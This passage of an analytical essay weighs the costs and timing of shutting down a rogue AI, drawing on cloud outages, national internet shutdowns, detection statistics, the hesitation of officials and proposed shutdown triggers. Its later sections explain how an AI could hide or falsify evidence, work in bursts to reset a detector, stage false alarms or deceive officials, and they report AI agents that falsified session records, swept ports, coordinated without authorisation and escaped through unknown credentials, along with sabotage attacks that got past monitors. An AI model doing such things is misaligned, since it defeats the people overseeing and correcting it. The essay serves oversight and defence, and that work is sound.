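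Parametrix used its own loss model, which draws on its records of past cloud failures and live monitoring of about 6,000 technology firms, but it gives no formula that outsiders could check. It left out smaller companies and the knock-on losses of firms that depended on the affected ones. Healthcare lost more than any other sector, but that figure covers only the companies' financial losses, not the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed. Parametrix also notes that a protective measure amplified the damage. A kill switch installed on thousands of machines could do the same if someone sent it a faulty command.

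On 20 October 2025, a fault in an internal naming system disabled much of Amazon Web Services' region in Northern Virginia. Core services were largely unavailable for 2 hours and 36 minutes, and many customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for another seven and a half hours. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million. The worst part came at night in the United States, which kept the cost down. The estimate excludes companies in other countries, although some of Amazon's worldwide services depend on that region.

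Another firm, CyberCube, estimated only what insurers would have to pay. Its range was $38 million to $581 million for an event that disrupted nearly 70,000 organisations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). Parametrix estimates that insurance usually covers 10 to 20 percent of a large company's loss in such an event. If that share held for the Amazon outage, CyberCube's range would imply total losses of $190 million to $5.8 billion.

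A longer outage would cost more. Parametrix also modelled 24-hour failures of two cloud regions that many British companies rely on, and estimated lost revenue of £1 billion for one and £650 million for the other. Those figures cover only the regions' direct users.

### What national internet shutdowns cost

Iran's government cut most of the population off from the internet for about 20 days in January 2026. It did so again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel began bombing the country, and that shutdown lasted 88 days, according to RFE/RL's *Iranians Have 'Become Poor' As War Shatters Already Reeling Economy*.

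ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) puts the direct cost at about $41 million a day, which is the digital economy's 4 percent share of Iran's daily output of about $1,016 million. The method assumes that the digital sector produces nothing during a shutdown and that the rest of the economy loses nothing. The first assumption makes the estimate too high, since Iran International reports that domestic platforms stayed available, and the second makes it too low. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct damage at $30 million to $40 million a day and the total at $70 million to $80 million. Over 88 days, his estimates come to at least $2.6 billion in direct damage and at most $7 billion in total.

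Even a single expert's estimates can vary widely. In Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, Abbas Ashtiani, an official of Iran's information technology guild, gave the daily cost as at least $10 million to $15 million. In the same newspaper's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran’s digital economy to brink*, he gave it as at least $30 million to $35 million. Both estimates supposedly cover direct, indirect and opportunity costs. The war makes all of these numbers harder to trust, because air strikes were destroying factories and a naval blockade was stopping oil exports at the same time.

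Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the worldwide cost of 212 government shutdowns in 28 countries at $19.7 billion. The figure comes from a calculator, built by the monitoring group NetBlocks, that uses public economic statistics and the length and extent of each shutdown. It covers social media blocks and deliberately slowed connections as well as complete blackouts. Top10VPN reviews the services people buy to get around such blocks, so it has some interest in a high number.

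### Patients and emergency calls

The clearest evidence of deaths from a shutdown comes from Afghanistan, where the Taliban cut internet and mobile phone service nationwide for 48 hours from 29 September 2025. *Out of reach* (2025), a report by the United Nations mission there (UNAMA), draws on interviews with 111 people in 32 of the country's 34 provinces.

Health workers attributed the deaths of nine children to the shutdown. Five malnourished children died in Badghis on the first night because an understaffed hospital couldn't call in its doctors. In Zabul, three died because staff couldn't reach relatives who could have brought blood from the blood bank. In Laghman, a woman with severe bleeding waited hours for transport after the hospital's ambulance broke down, and her baby died.

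One health worker said the hospital normally received dozens of emergency calls a day from the surrounding districts and got none during the blackout. People walked to police checkpoints to report emergencies, and a family whose house was on fire could not call the fire brigade.

Nine is not an estimate of the death toll, because the mission spoke to only a few people and didn't compare deaths in those two days with deaths on ordinary days. Some of the children might have died anyway, and the interviewers probably missed other deaths. A richer country has more ambulances and more staff on duty, but its hospitals also rely more on computers. *When the lights went out* reports that during the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal, Portuguese hospitals lost access to electronic records and prescriptions within minutes, and callers temporarily could not reach the emergency number, 112. The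 health minister said that staff later dealt with all the missed calls.

### Why none of these figures fits

Engineers tried to restore service from the first minute of the CrowdStrike and Amazon failures, but in a shutdown against an AI they would try to keep service off until they had found the AI's copies, which could take days or weeks. The CrowdStrike failure also left the networks and most cloud services running, so companies could coordinate their repairs.

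A shutdown confined to AI data centres might be cheaper than the Amazon outage if payments, email and hospital systems ran elsewhere. But these systems often run in the same data centres, because an operator may rent out ordinary servers and AI chips in one building. None of these outages shows the cost of losing AI services alone.

The national shutdowns are a closer comparison because governments ordered and maintained them. But Iran and Afghanistan have small digital economies, and their governments could make exceptions. Iran's telecommunications companies offered selected businesses a service called "Pro Internet", and the Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register. Such exceptions make a shutdown cheaper, but each one leaves a connection that a rogue AI could use.

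ASL19's multiplication can be used to roughly estimate losses in other countries. An economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the American one, and gets a tenth of it from the digital sector would lose $8 billion a day, or about $50 billion in six days. Neither figure includes deaths or losses in other sectors. Vermeer does not estimate the cost of a global internet shutdown, but he expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared for it, because industrial control systems, finance, traffic control and public safety all depend on the network.

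### The decision threshold

The decision threshold is the probability of a real emergency above which a shutdown is better than doing nothing. It depends on the loss the shutdown causes (K), the loss a successful shutdown averts when the emergency is real (B), and the probability that the shutdown works (q). Let p be the probability that the emergency is real.

If officials do nothing, the expected loss is p × B. If they order the shutdown, they pay K whether or not the alarm is real, and they still suffer B if the emergency is real and the shutdown fails. Their expected loss is then K + p × (1 − q) × B. The shutdown is the better choice when this is smaller than p × B, which simplifies to

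p > K ÷ (q × B)

Suppose a shutdown costs $50 billion and would avert a loss of $5 trillion if it worked. If it has an 80 percent chance of working, officials should act once they see a 1.25 percent chance that the alarm is real, even though they still think it is almost certainly false. If the shutdown has only a 10 percent chance of working, they need to be 10 percent sure. Below a 1 percent chance, the shutdown costs more than it can be expected to save, even if the alarm is certain to be real.

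Delay lowers q, so officials need to be more certain before acting. Suppose each copy of an AI has a 1 percent chance of surviving a shutdown, the number of copies doubles every 12 hours, and the shutdown succeeds only if it removes every copy. With the same K and B, the threshold changes as follows.

| Time since the first copy | Copies | Chance that the shutdown works | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
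| 0 days | 1 | 99% | 1.0% |
| 2 days | 16 | 85% | 1.2% |
| 3 days | 64 | 53% | 1.9% |
| 3.5 days | 128 | 28% | 3.6% |
| 4 days | 256 | 8% | 13% |
| 4.5 days | 512 | 0.6% | No certainty is enough |

The confidence needed to justify a shutdown hardly changes for two days. Between the third day and the middle of the fifth, it rises from 2 percent to a level that nobody can reach. Officials who spend this time gathering evidence may become steadily more confident without ever being confident enough to act. In practice the threshold would rise less abruptly, because a shutdown that removes most copies still gains some useful time.

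The formula compares acting now with never acting, but officials can usually also check first and decide afterwards. Suppose they put the chance of a real emergency at 5 percent, four times the threshold, and a shutdown now would work with 80 percent probability. The expected benefit of shutting down now, after subtracting the cost, is $150 billion. If a quick check could settle the matter and the chance of success afterwards were still 75 percent, the expected benefit of checking first would be $185 billion, because officials would avoid the cost of a needless shutdown 19 times out of 20. Checking first is better than acting now as long as the chance of success stays above 61 percent. With the copies in the table, the chance takes about 14 hours to fall from 80 to 61 percent. If the number of copies doubled every hour, it would take a little over one hour.

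A smaller K also lowers the threshold, which is the case for starting with cheap steps that responders can reverse.

### How much depends on a guess

The example's $5 trillion value for B is invented. It is less than 5 percent of the world's annual economic output, and it is far too high for an AI that steals computing time and far too low for one that could kill millions of people. The threshold for acting is inversely proportional to B. With an 80 percent chance of success, it is 12.5 percent if B is $500 billion and 0.125 percent if B is $50 trillion, so officials who agreed about all the evidence could still differ by a factor of 100 on how sure they had to be.

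The average cost of an emergency can hide how much the decision depends on rare, extreme cases. Suppose that 99 in 100 real emergencies would cost $50 billion each and the hundredth would cost $500 trillion. The average is about $5 trillion, almost all of it from the one extreme case. In the 99 milder emergencies, a $50 billion shutdown would cost at least as much as it saved, so evidence about what an AI can do would be more useful to officials than further proof that it had escaped.

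In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They divide the path to extinction into steps, such as large-scale spread, failed intervention and failed recovery, and argue that evidence for one step doesn't establish the whole path. An official who responds to proof of an escape by counting the full harm of human extinction is treating the remaining steps as certain.

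Most people would reject the conclusion that officials should shut everything down at any alarm, however implausible. Yet that conclusion follows if the loss of humanity's future has no upper limit, as some would say, because B is then infinite and the threshold is zero. There are also reasons to reject the argument itself.

A broad shutdown might itself do unlimited harm, by provoking a war or disabling computers people needed to fight a real rogue AI. Vermeer thinks a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would be justified only if it hurt the AI's prospects more than humanity's. If shutting down and not shutting down both carry a small chance of an infinite loss, the formula no longer gives an answer.

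The argument also leaves out how one false alarm affects the response to the next. A threshold of 1.25 percent means accepting up to 79 needless shutdowns for every justified one, at a total cost of almost $4 trillion, and a threshold of zero means accepting any number. Long before the 79th, a government would probably lose the power to order another, and operators would stop taking its orders seriously. K should include this damage, so it should be larger than the bill for a single outage.

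None of this makes a low threshold unreasonable. Waiting for the near-certainty that a court might want would be justified only if the danger seemed very small or a shutdown seemed very unlikely to succeed. Vermeer's analysis starts from a case in which someone has already determined that the AI is a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat. On the figures used here, a government that waited for that determination would often act too late.

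### How often an alarm is real

To use the threshold, officials need to know how likely it is that a given alarm is real. That depends on both the detector's accuracy and how often real emergencies happen.

Suppose there is one real event in ten years. A detector catches 99 percent of real events and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of ordinary days. Ten years have about 3,650 days, so the detector produces 3.65 false alarms on average and 0.99 true ones. The share of alarms that are real is

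0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 3.65) = 21 percent

A detector that gives no false alarm on 99.9 percent of ordinary days is therefore still wrong almost four out of five times it sounds. False alarms outnumber real ones because ordinary days are so much more common than days with a real threat, which is known as the base-rate problem.

Small changes in the set-up greatly change the share of alarms that are real. If the detector makes a fresh judgement every hour, with the same error rate per judgement, it produces about 88 false alarms in ten years, and only 1.1 percent of its alarms are real. If ten companies each run a daily detector and there is still only one real event among them, 2.6 percent of their alarms are real. The share also depends on how often real events happen, which nobody knows. With one real event a year, 73 percent of the original detector's alarms would be real, compared with 2.6 percent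 if there were one a century.

The 21 percent chance that an alarm is real is well above both thresholds, 1.25 and 10 percent, so officials in the earlier example should act on every alarm, even though most are false. The hourly detector's 1.1 percent is just below the lower threshold.

A second detector can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the two will almost never raise a false alarm on the same day, and more than 99 percent of their joint alarms will be real. But detectors often make the same mistakes. A hacking test that triggers one monitoring system will probably trigger another. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only about 35 percent of joint alarms will be real.

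### The price of waiting for more evidence

A monitoring system can keep collecting data until the evidence is strong enough, rather than deciding from one day's data, but the alarm may then come too late. Statisticians call the study of this trade-off quickest detection.

*Continuous Inspection Schemes* (E. S. Page, 1954) introduced the best-known method of change detection, to help factories notice when a production line had started making faulty goods. The method keeps a running score. An observation that is more likely if something has gone wrong raises the score, and one that is more likely in normal operation lowers it. The size of each step is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The score never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a fixed limit.

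In normal operation the score keeps drifting back to zero, and only a freak run of misleading observations can push it to the limit. The average time between such runs grows exponentially as the limit rises. After a real change, however, the score climbs at a roughly steady rate, so the time it takes to reach the limit grows only in proportion to the limit. Together these facts give the approximation

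average delay ≈ ln(T) ÷ I

where T is the average time between false alarms and I is the information that the observations bring per hour. Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that when false alarms are rare, no method can do substantially better, even if the change comes at the worst possible moment.

Evidence is measured here in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds that something is wrong by about 2.7. Suppose a detection system gains 0.5 nats an hour from the signs of a rogue AI. If the system's operators accept one false alarm a month (730 hours), it takes about 13 hours on average to detect the AI. If they accept only one in ten years, it takes about 23 hours, so less than ten hours of extra delay makes false alarms 120 times rarer.

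Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how fast the AI spreads. The table shows how many copies would exist by the time of the alarm, starting from one and assuming there were enough machines to run them.

| False alarms accepted | Average delay | Copies if they double every 12 hours | Copies if they double every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 13 hours | 2 | 9,000 |
| One a year | 18 hours | 3 | 290,000 |
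| One in ten years | 23 hours | 4 | 7 million |

Against the slower AI, the stricter standard is clearly worth it. If every false alarm led to a $50 billion shutdown, one false alarm a month would cost $600 billion a year, while one every ten years would cost an average of $5 billion a year. Waiting to meet the stricter standard allows only about two more copies. Against the faster AI, even the laxest standard in the table would be met too late for a shutdown that can handle 1,000 copies. The figures for the faster AI are probably too pessimistic, though, because thousands of copies would leave more traces than one, so the evidence would come in faster as they spread.

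Albert Shiryaev solved a related problem in 1963, in which the observer starts with an estimate of how likely the change is. The best policy is to sound the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a fixed level, similar to the decision threshold. The level can stay fixed because Shiryaev assumed that each hour of delay does the same harm, an assumption that fails when copies are multiplying, since each hour then does more harm than the last.

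### When the AI suppresses the evidence

All of these results assume that the signs of trouble don't depend on who is watching for them. That is true of a worn machine in a factory, but a rogue AI might try to make its outputs look normal.

If an AI hid nine tenths of the evidence, the information rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 nats an hour, and the delays of 13 and 23 hours would grow to about 5.5 and 9.5 days. If it hid everything, the rate would be zero. The observations would then look the same whether or not an AI was loose, so no limit could tell the two cases apart, and making the detector more sensitive would only produce more false alarms.

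An AI could also work in short bursts. Page's score falls back towards zero during normal activity, so an AI that broke into one machine and then behaved normally for a day could undo most of the increase in the score. A score that never fell would avoid this problem, but harmless events would eventually add up to a false alarm.

Falsified records are worse than missing ones. If a monitor treats clean logs as a sign of normal operation, each clean hour lowers its suspicion score, so the AI benefits from faking more of them. OpenAI's agents had already falsified some session records, though only to fool an automatic scorer.

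Defenders can reduce the problem by relying on measurements that the AI cannot alter, such as a building's electricity use or traffic counts from network equipment it hasn't reached. These provide less information per hour than a full log, since a busy GPU draws about the same power whoever is using it. A detector that used only such data would take longer to reach the same limit, and the AI could be copying itself in the meantime.

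## Why do people with the power to stop something hesitate?

OpenAI has not published its staff's reasons for advising on 27 June 2026 that the agents' run did not need to stop. The best evidence about this kind of reluctance comes from other fields, where researchers have had many more decisions to study.

### A certain cost and an invisible benefit

A shutdown costs money at once, and everybody knows who ordered it. If it prevents a disaster, the person who ordered it can't prove that the disaster would otherwise have happened, so the shutdown may look needless.

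This can push an official's personal threshold for acting far above the one that would be best for society. In the earlier example, a shutdown with an 80 percent chance of working was worth ordering at a 1.25 percent chance of a real emergency. Suppose the official expects some blame for any shutdown, and ten times as much for a disaster that a shutdown failed to prevent or that nobody tried to stop. A purely self-interested official would then act only above 12.5 percent. If a shutdown and a disaster each led to dismissal, the official would never act, however strong the evidence, because the penalty would be the same for both even though a disaster can be a hundred times worse.

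That argument is about incentives, and many officials care about more than their jobs. But people also hesitate to accept a sure loss when nobody will blame them for it. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent. In a related experiment with a slightly larger penalty, players failed to salt on more than half of the nights when the chance of frost was just above the break-even point, but salted needlessly on only about a fifth of the nights when it was just below. The money was imaginary apart from a small prize, so real managers might be more careful, or more reluctant to spend.

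A company that stops its own AI also loses revenue. Colgan and colleagues list commercial concerns among the reasons a developer might refuse to act, but offer no data. A case from June 2026 provides a little evidence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's strongest models because someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after releasing one of them to the public. It objected that the flaw was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. The public model returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method.

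Anthropic obeyed the order even though it could lose sales and the government never stated the order's legal basis. Its objections suggest it wouldn't have withdrawn the models on its own. It may have objected out of commercial self-interest or because it honestly thought the danger was small, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

### When nobody is clearly responsible

Before dawn on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Anybody may press such a button, and it is usually safe to do so. But when everyone has the authority to act, each person can assume that someone else will. The case is unusual, though.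 Perez cites a study of security camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

To find out how often people stop a harmful AI, Perez examined about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each report under rules Perez had fixed beforehand. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. In cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical means.

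The 80 percent figure probably overstates how often people fail to act, because a database of harms seldom includes an AI that somebody stopped before it did harm. The reasons people didn't act are more informative than the figure. Much of what looks like hesitation may be a lack of power, which encouraging people to be bolder wouldn't fix.

### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots rarely abandon a landing when the rules require it. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it descends past a set height. In that case, airline policy requires the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Pilots have the authority and training to do this. Going around takes some extra time and fuel, and the pilots' own lives are at stake.

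*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a Flight Safety Foundation report, puts the share of unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 percent. Crews abandon the landing and go around in only about 3 percent of those. Out of a million approaches, 35,000 to 40,000 would be unstable, and crews would break off little more than a thousand of them. Airlines have only a few accidents per million flights, so nearly all the others end in a safe landing. Pilots who ignore the rule to go around when unstable therefore keep receiving evidence that it is too strict.

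To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, the Foundation commissioned a survey that 2,340 pilots completed. It asked them to describe a recent unstable approach, including what they had noticed, how risky it had seemed and what pressure they had felt. Pilots who had recently continued one such approach and gone around on another were randomly assigned one to describe, which made the two decisions easier to compare. The researchers concluded that pilots don't consider the criteria realistic and underestimate the risks of landing, and that managers largely tolerate the violations. Only 164 managers completed a parallel survey, out of 880 visits to its website. The researchers took the poor response as a sign that managers weren't interested in the problem, but it also makes the managers' answers less reliable.

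The pilots' reluctance is partly justified. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The Foundation found that its own guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and it proposed new criteria. Its estimate that go-arounds could prevent 54 percent of all accidents is also shaky. The Foundation multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65 percent) by the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, that a go-around could have avoided (83 percent). But excursions are only one kind of landing accident. Just over half of the excursions followed a stable approach, so following the unstable-approach rule more strictly wouldn't have prevented them.

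Even so, some crews continue when they shouldn't. In a 1999 study of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents, investigators found "press-on-itis", continuing despite signs that they should stop, in 42 percent. Crews are tempted to wait because an unstable approach may still settle down. A pilot who continues for a few more seconds will know more but have less height and runway left. Officials who wait for proof that an AI has escaped face a similar trade-off over hours or days, and a mistaken shutdown would have far worse consequences for them than a second approach has for a pilot.

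### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so researchers can use them to test whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They inferred from the casualties that people had responded less to warnings in areas with more false alarms, but they did not observe people's responses directly.

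For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. In their statistical model, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. But only 11 percent of the sampled households responded. The explanation is also unclear, because people's impressions of how often false alarms occurred hardly matched the real ratio. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at only 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. People who hadn't noticed the false alarms are unlikely to have learned from them to distrust warnings, so something else about those counties may be responsible.

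Other studies found no effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the local false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average respondent lived in a county where almost nine in ten warnings were false, which may have left too few reliable counties for a clear comparison. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had no safe place to go, so what looked like indifference was often a lack of means, as in Perez's incidents.

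In the road-salting game, LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often a computerised adviser recommended salt on nights that didn't freeze. Players made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, probably because an adviser that rarely raises a false alarm also misses more real frosts. Lowering the rate slightly didn't significantly change whether players followed the advice, and showing them the probability of frost helped more. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment about sounding a siren, also found that players responded better to probabilities than to flat recommendations. If a warning gives a 20 percent chance of an emergency, it is still credible after four false alarms in five because that is the rate it predicted, but a warning that says "shut down now" looks wrong all four times.

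People can tire of alarms even when the danger is real. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) studied more than 3,000 alerts sent to smartphones. An earlier version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that people's responses prevented 35 to 45 percent of civilian casualties. But the responses weakened over time, and the quality of the alerts didn't explain why. A sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later periods. The decline could be reversed. People reacted much more strongly on days when the government made special announcements about the war, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023).

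These studies suggest that false alarms have a modest effect at most when people lose only a few minutes in a shelter each time. A needless shutdown of a country's data centres would be far more expensive and much harder to forget, so the effect on officials could be larger. Nobody can test that until there have been several such shutdowns. False alarms might also lead officials to delay a shutdown rather than refuse it. In the town of Carnation, where a warning siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to work out if an alarm was real. A data centre operator who did the same would add to the recognition time.

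### When holding back was right

In three cases, people who hesitated may have prevented a nuclear war. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip filled American warning messages with false numbers of incoming missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because it mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

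These cases are better evidence for checking a warning than for doing nothing. In 1979 and 1980, American officers compared the warnings with data from other sensors, which showed no attack. The only step they withheld was a nuclear strike, which would have been irreversible. Meanwhile, the air force took reversible steps, sending up fighters in 1979 and having bomber crews start their engines in 1980.

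The cases also can't show how much harm hesitation does when an alarm is real, because all three alarms were false. But the decisions were sensible even without hindsight. A mistaken launch would have killed millions of people and probably provoked a real attack, while waiting a few minutes for confirmation would still have left either country able to retaliate from its submarines after a first strike.

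A rogue AI that is copying itself reverses part of this argument, because waiting becomes harder to undo than acting. An operator who disconnects a data centre by mistake can reconnect it an hour later, but one who waits an hour too long may never find all the copies.

The longer and broader a shutdown is, the less reversible it becomes. Afghanistan's network was reconnected after 48 hours, but health workers attributed the deaths of nine children to the blackout. A shutdown lasting weeks would also bankrupt some companies and make patients miss treatment they couldn't make up later. An official considering the widespread power shutdown that Gruetzemacher describes should probably be about as reluctant as a missile commander, but that much reluctance makes little sense when shutting down one building full of AI chips.

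### How an adversary could exploit hesitation

An adversary could stage false alarms until people stopped responding. The detector in the earlier example raised fewer than five alarms in ten years, and 21 percent of them were real. If a rogue AI or a hostile government added 75 staged alarms over the same period, about one every seven weeks, the share of real alarms would fall to 1.2 percent, just below the 1.25 percent threshold. Officials who followed the formula would ignore the real alarm, even if they were not tired, frightened or careless. If they instead responded to every alarm, the adversary could make them shut down their own infrastructure repeatedly.

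Unlike ordinary errors, staged alarms can give investigators evidence of an adversary, if they find out that one was deliberate. A sudden series of unexplained alarms should therefore make officials more suspicious. To avoid suspicion, the adversary would have to make each alarm look like a routine fault, which is harder if people investigate every false alarm properly instead of resetting the system.

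Human attackers have already used repetition to wear down people's caution. In 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password sent the contractor repeated login requests until the contractor approved one. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal. Israel partly mobilised in May at considerable expense, but no attack came, and in October it ordered a full mobilisation only on the day Egypt attacked. Historians disagree about how much of the earlier alarm Egypt caused deliberately, and Israel's leaders had other reasons for expecting no war.

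The opposite tactic is to persuade people that nothing is wrong. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them falsified monitoring data. They describe no case in which an AI has done this to people deciding on a shutdown, but there is evidence of some of the behavior it would involve. OpenAI's agents falsified session records to fool an automatic scorer, and Perez cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which every leading model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

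An AI might be able to delay an expensive shutdown without convincing anyone that all is well, because people who dread ordering it may need only a plausible reason to wait another day. Deceiving an experienced security team for weeks would still be much harder than cheating in a test.

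## Can triggers agreed in advance save time?

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that starts a shutdown, or at least obliges someone to decide on one. It lets officials make much of the decision earlier and more calmly, instead of when they are judging an alert in the middle of the night, under the pressures that make people hesitate. Triggers shorten only the response after an alert, so they don't help while an AI hides well enough to avoid setting one off.

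### Four designs

Triggers differ in how much they leave to people. An automatic shutdown stops the activity as soon as a sensor detects the agreed condition. A default-to-stop rule gives people a set time to show that the alert is false, and the activity stops if they don't. Delegated authority lets the person on the spot stop the activity without asking a superior. A duty to decide requires named people to decide by a deadline whether to stop.

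| Design | Delay it removes | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | Everything between the alert and the order | Time before the alert, and execution |
| Default-to-stop rule | Any recognition and authorisation time beyond the set limit | Time before the alert, the limit itself, and execution |
| Delegated authority | Most of the authorisation time | Recognition, the person's own hesitation, and execution |
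| Duty to decide | The wait before anyone takes up the question | The deliberation, and execution if the answer is to stop |

The four designs would have worked differently on 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's staff traced a port sweep to the company's own agents and advised that the run could continue. An automatic shutdown tied to port sweeps would have ended the run within minutes, but it would also have ended many harmless hacking tests. Delegated authority would probably have changed nothing, because the people on call understood what the agents were doing and saw no need to stop them. A duty to decide might have brought the question to senior staff, who didn't yet know about the agents' message board. Under a default-to-stop rule, the on-call staff would have had to prove the alert false, which is harder than finding a reason not to worry.

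### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted a default-to-stop rule for its own experiments. AI monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive". The teams may also end the experiment immediately.

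If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should follow a flag within an hour. On 19 July, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first stop. An AI that doubled its copies every hour would have about 24 times as many after the extra 4 hours and 34 minutes.

The rule doesn't make clear what counts as a false positive. The alert of 27 June was accurate, since agents were sweeping ports, but staff who considered this normal in a hacking test might still have called it a false positive. The rule also belongs to the system that monitors the models' reasoning, whereas the June alert came from a separate security tool.

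A second project may close part of this gap. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security. Agents had done the first two by the end of June. The protocol is also supposed to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

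OpenAI "expects" its teams to pause, which is weaker than an automatic pause. Pilots mostly ignore a similar rule about unstable approaches. OpenAI is building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if nobody answers a page within a short time. That would help at 5 a.m. on a Sunday, but not when a responder answers promptly and wrongly declares the alert false. According to Axios, OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

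Carrying out a shutdown also needs work, because OpenAI took ten days to find the last version of its research model. OpenAI is developing tools that would let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task.

A stop also needs a rule for restarting. OpenAI had in effect already stopped its hacking evaluations on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A faster trigger would have achieved little unless the rule had also kept the evaluations off until someone had dealt with the agents' behaviour as well as the faulty software.

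### Rules and tools elsewhere

According to Axios, Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdown. Its monitors can flag suspicious behaviour, stall risky actions and alert people. In ten trials with 40 specially designed attacks, 20 attacks escaped detection every time and only eight were caught every time. A 30-minute limit does not help against attacks that a monitor misses, because the countdown starts only when an attack is detected.

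MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch to companies that use AI agents. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or the whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This makes a shutdown faster to carry out, but the operator still has to decide on it. The product would also do little about credentials that nobody knew the agent had, which the rogue AI in the Brown University scenario uses to escape this kind of measure.

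In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building a default-to-stop rule into AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence. If licences lasted a week, a chip in a hijacked server would stop within a week of the authorities refusing to renew its licence, even if nobody knew where the chip was. None of the company rules could do that. But the authorities would have to know which licence belonged to the hijacked chip, or refuse to renew a great many at once. The think tank accepts that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep working.

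### The AI Kill Switch Act

American officials have no quick and clearly lawful way to shut down an AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow down or shut down its system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. A press release from Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach, but the published draft is dated 13 July, so most of the work must have been done before the disclosure.

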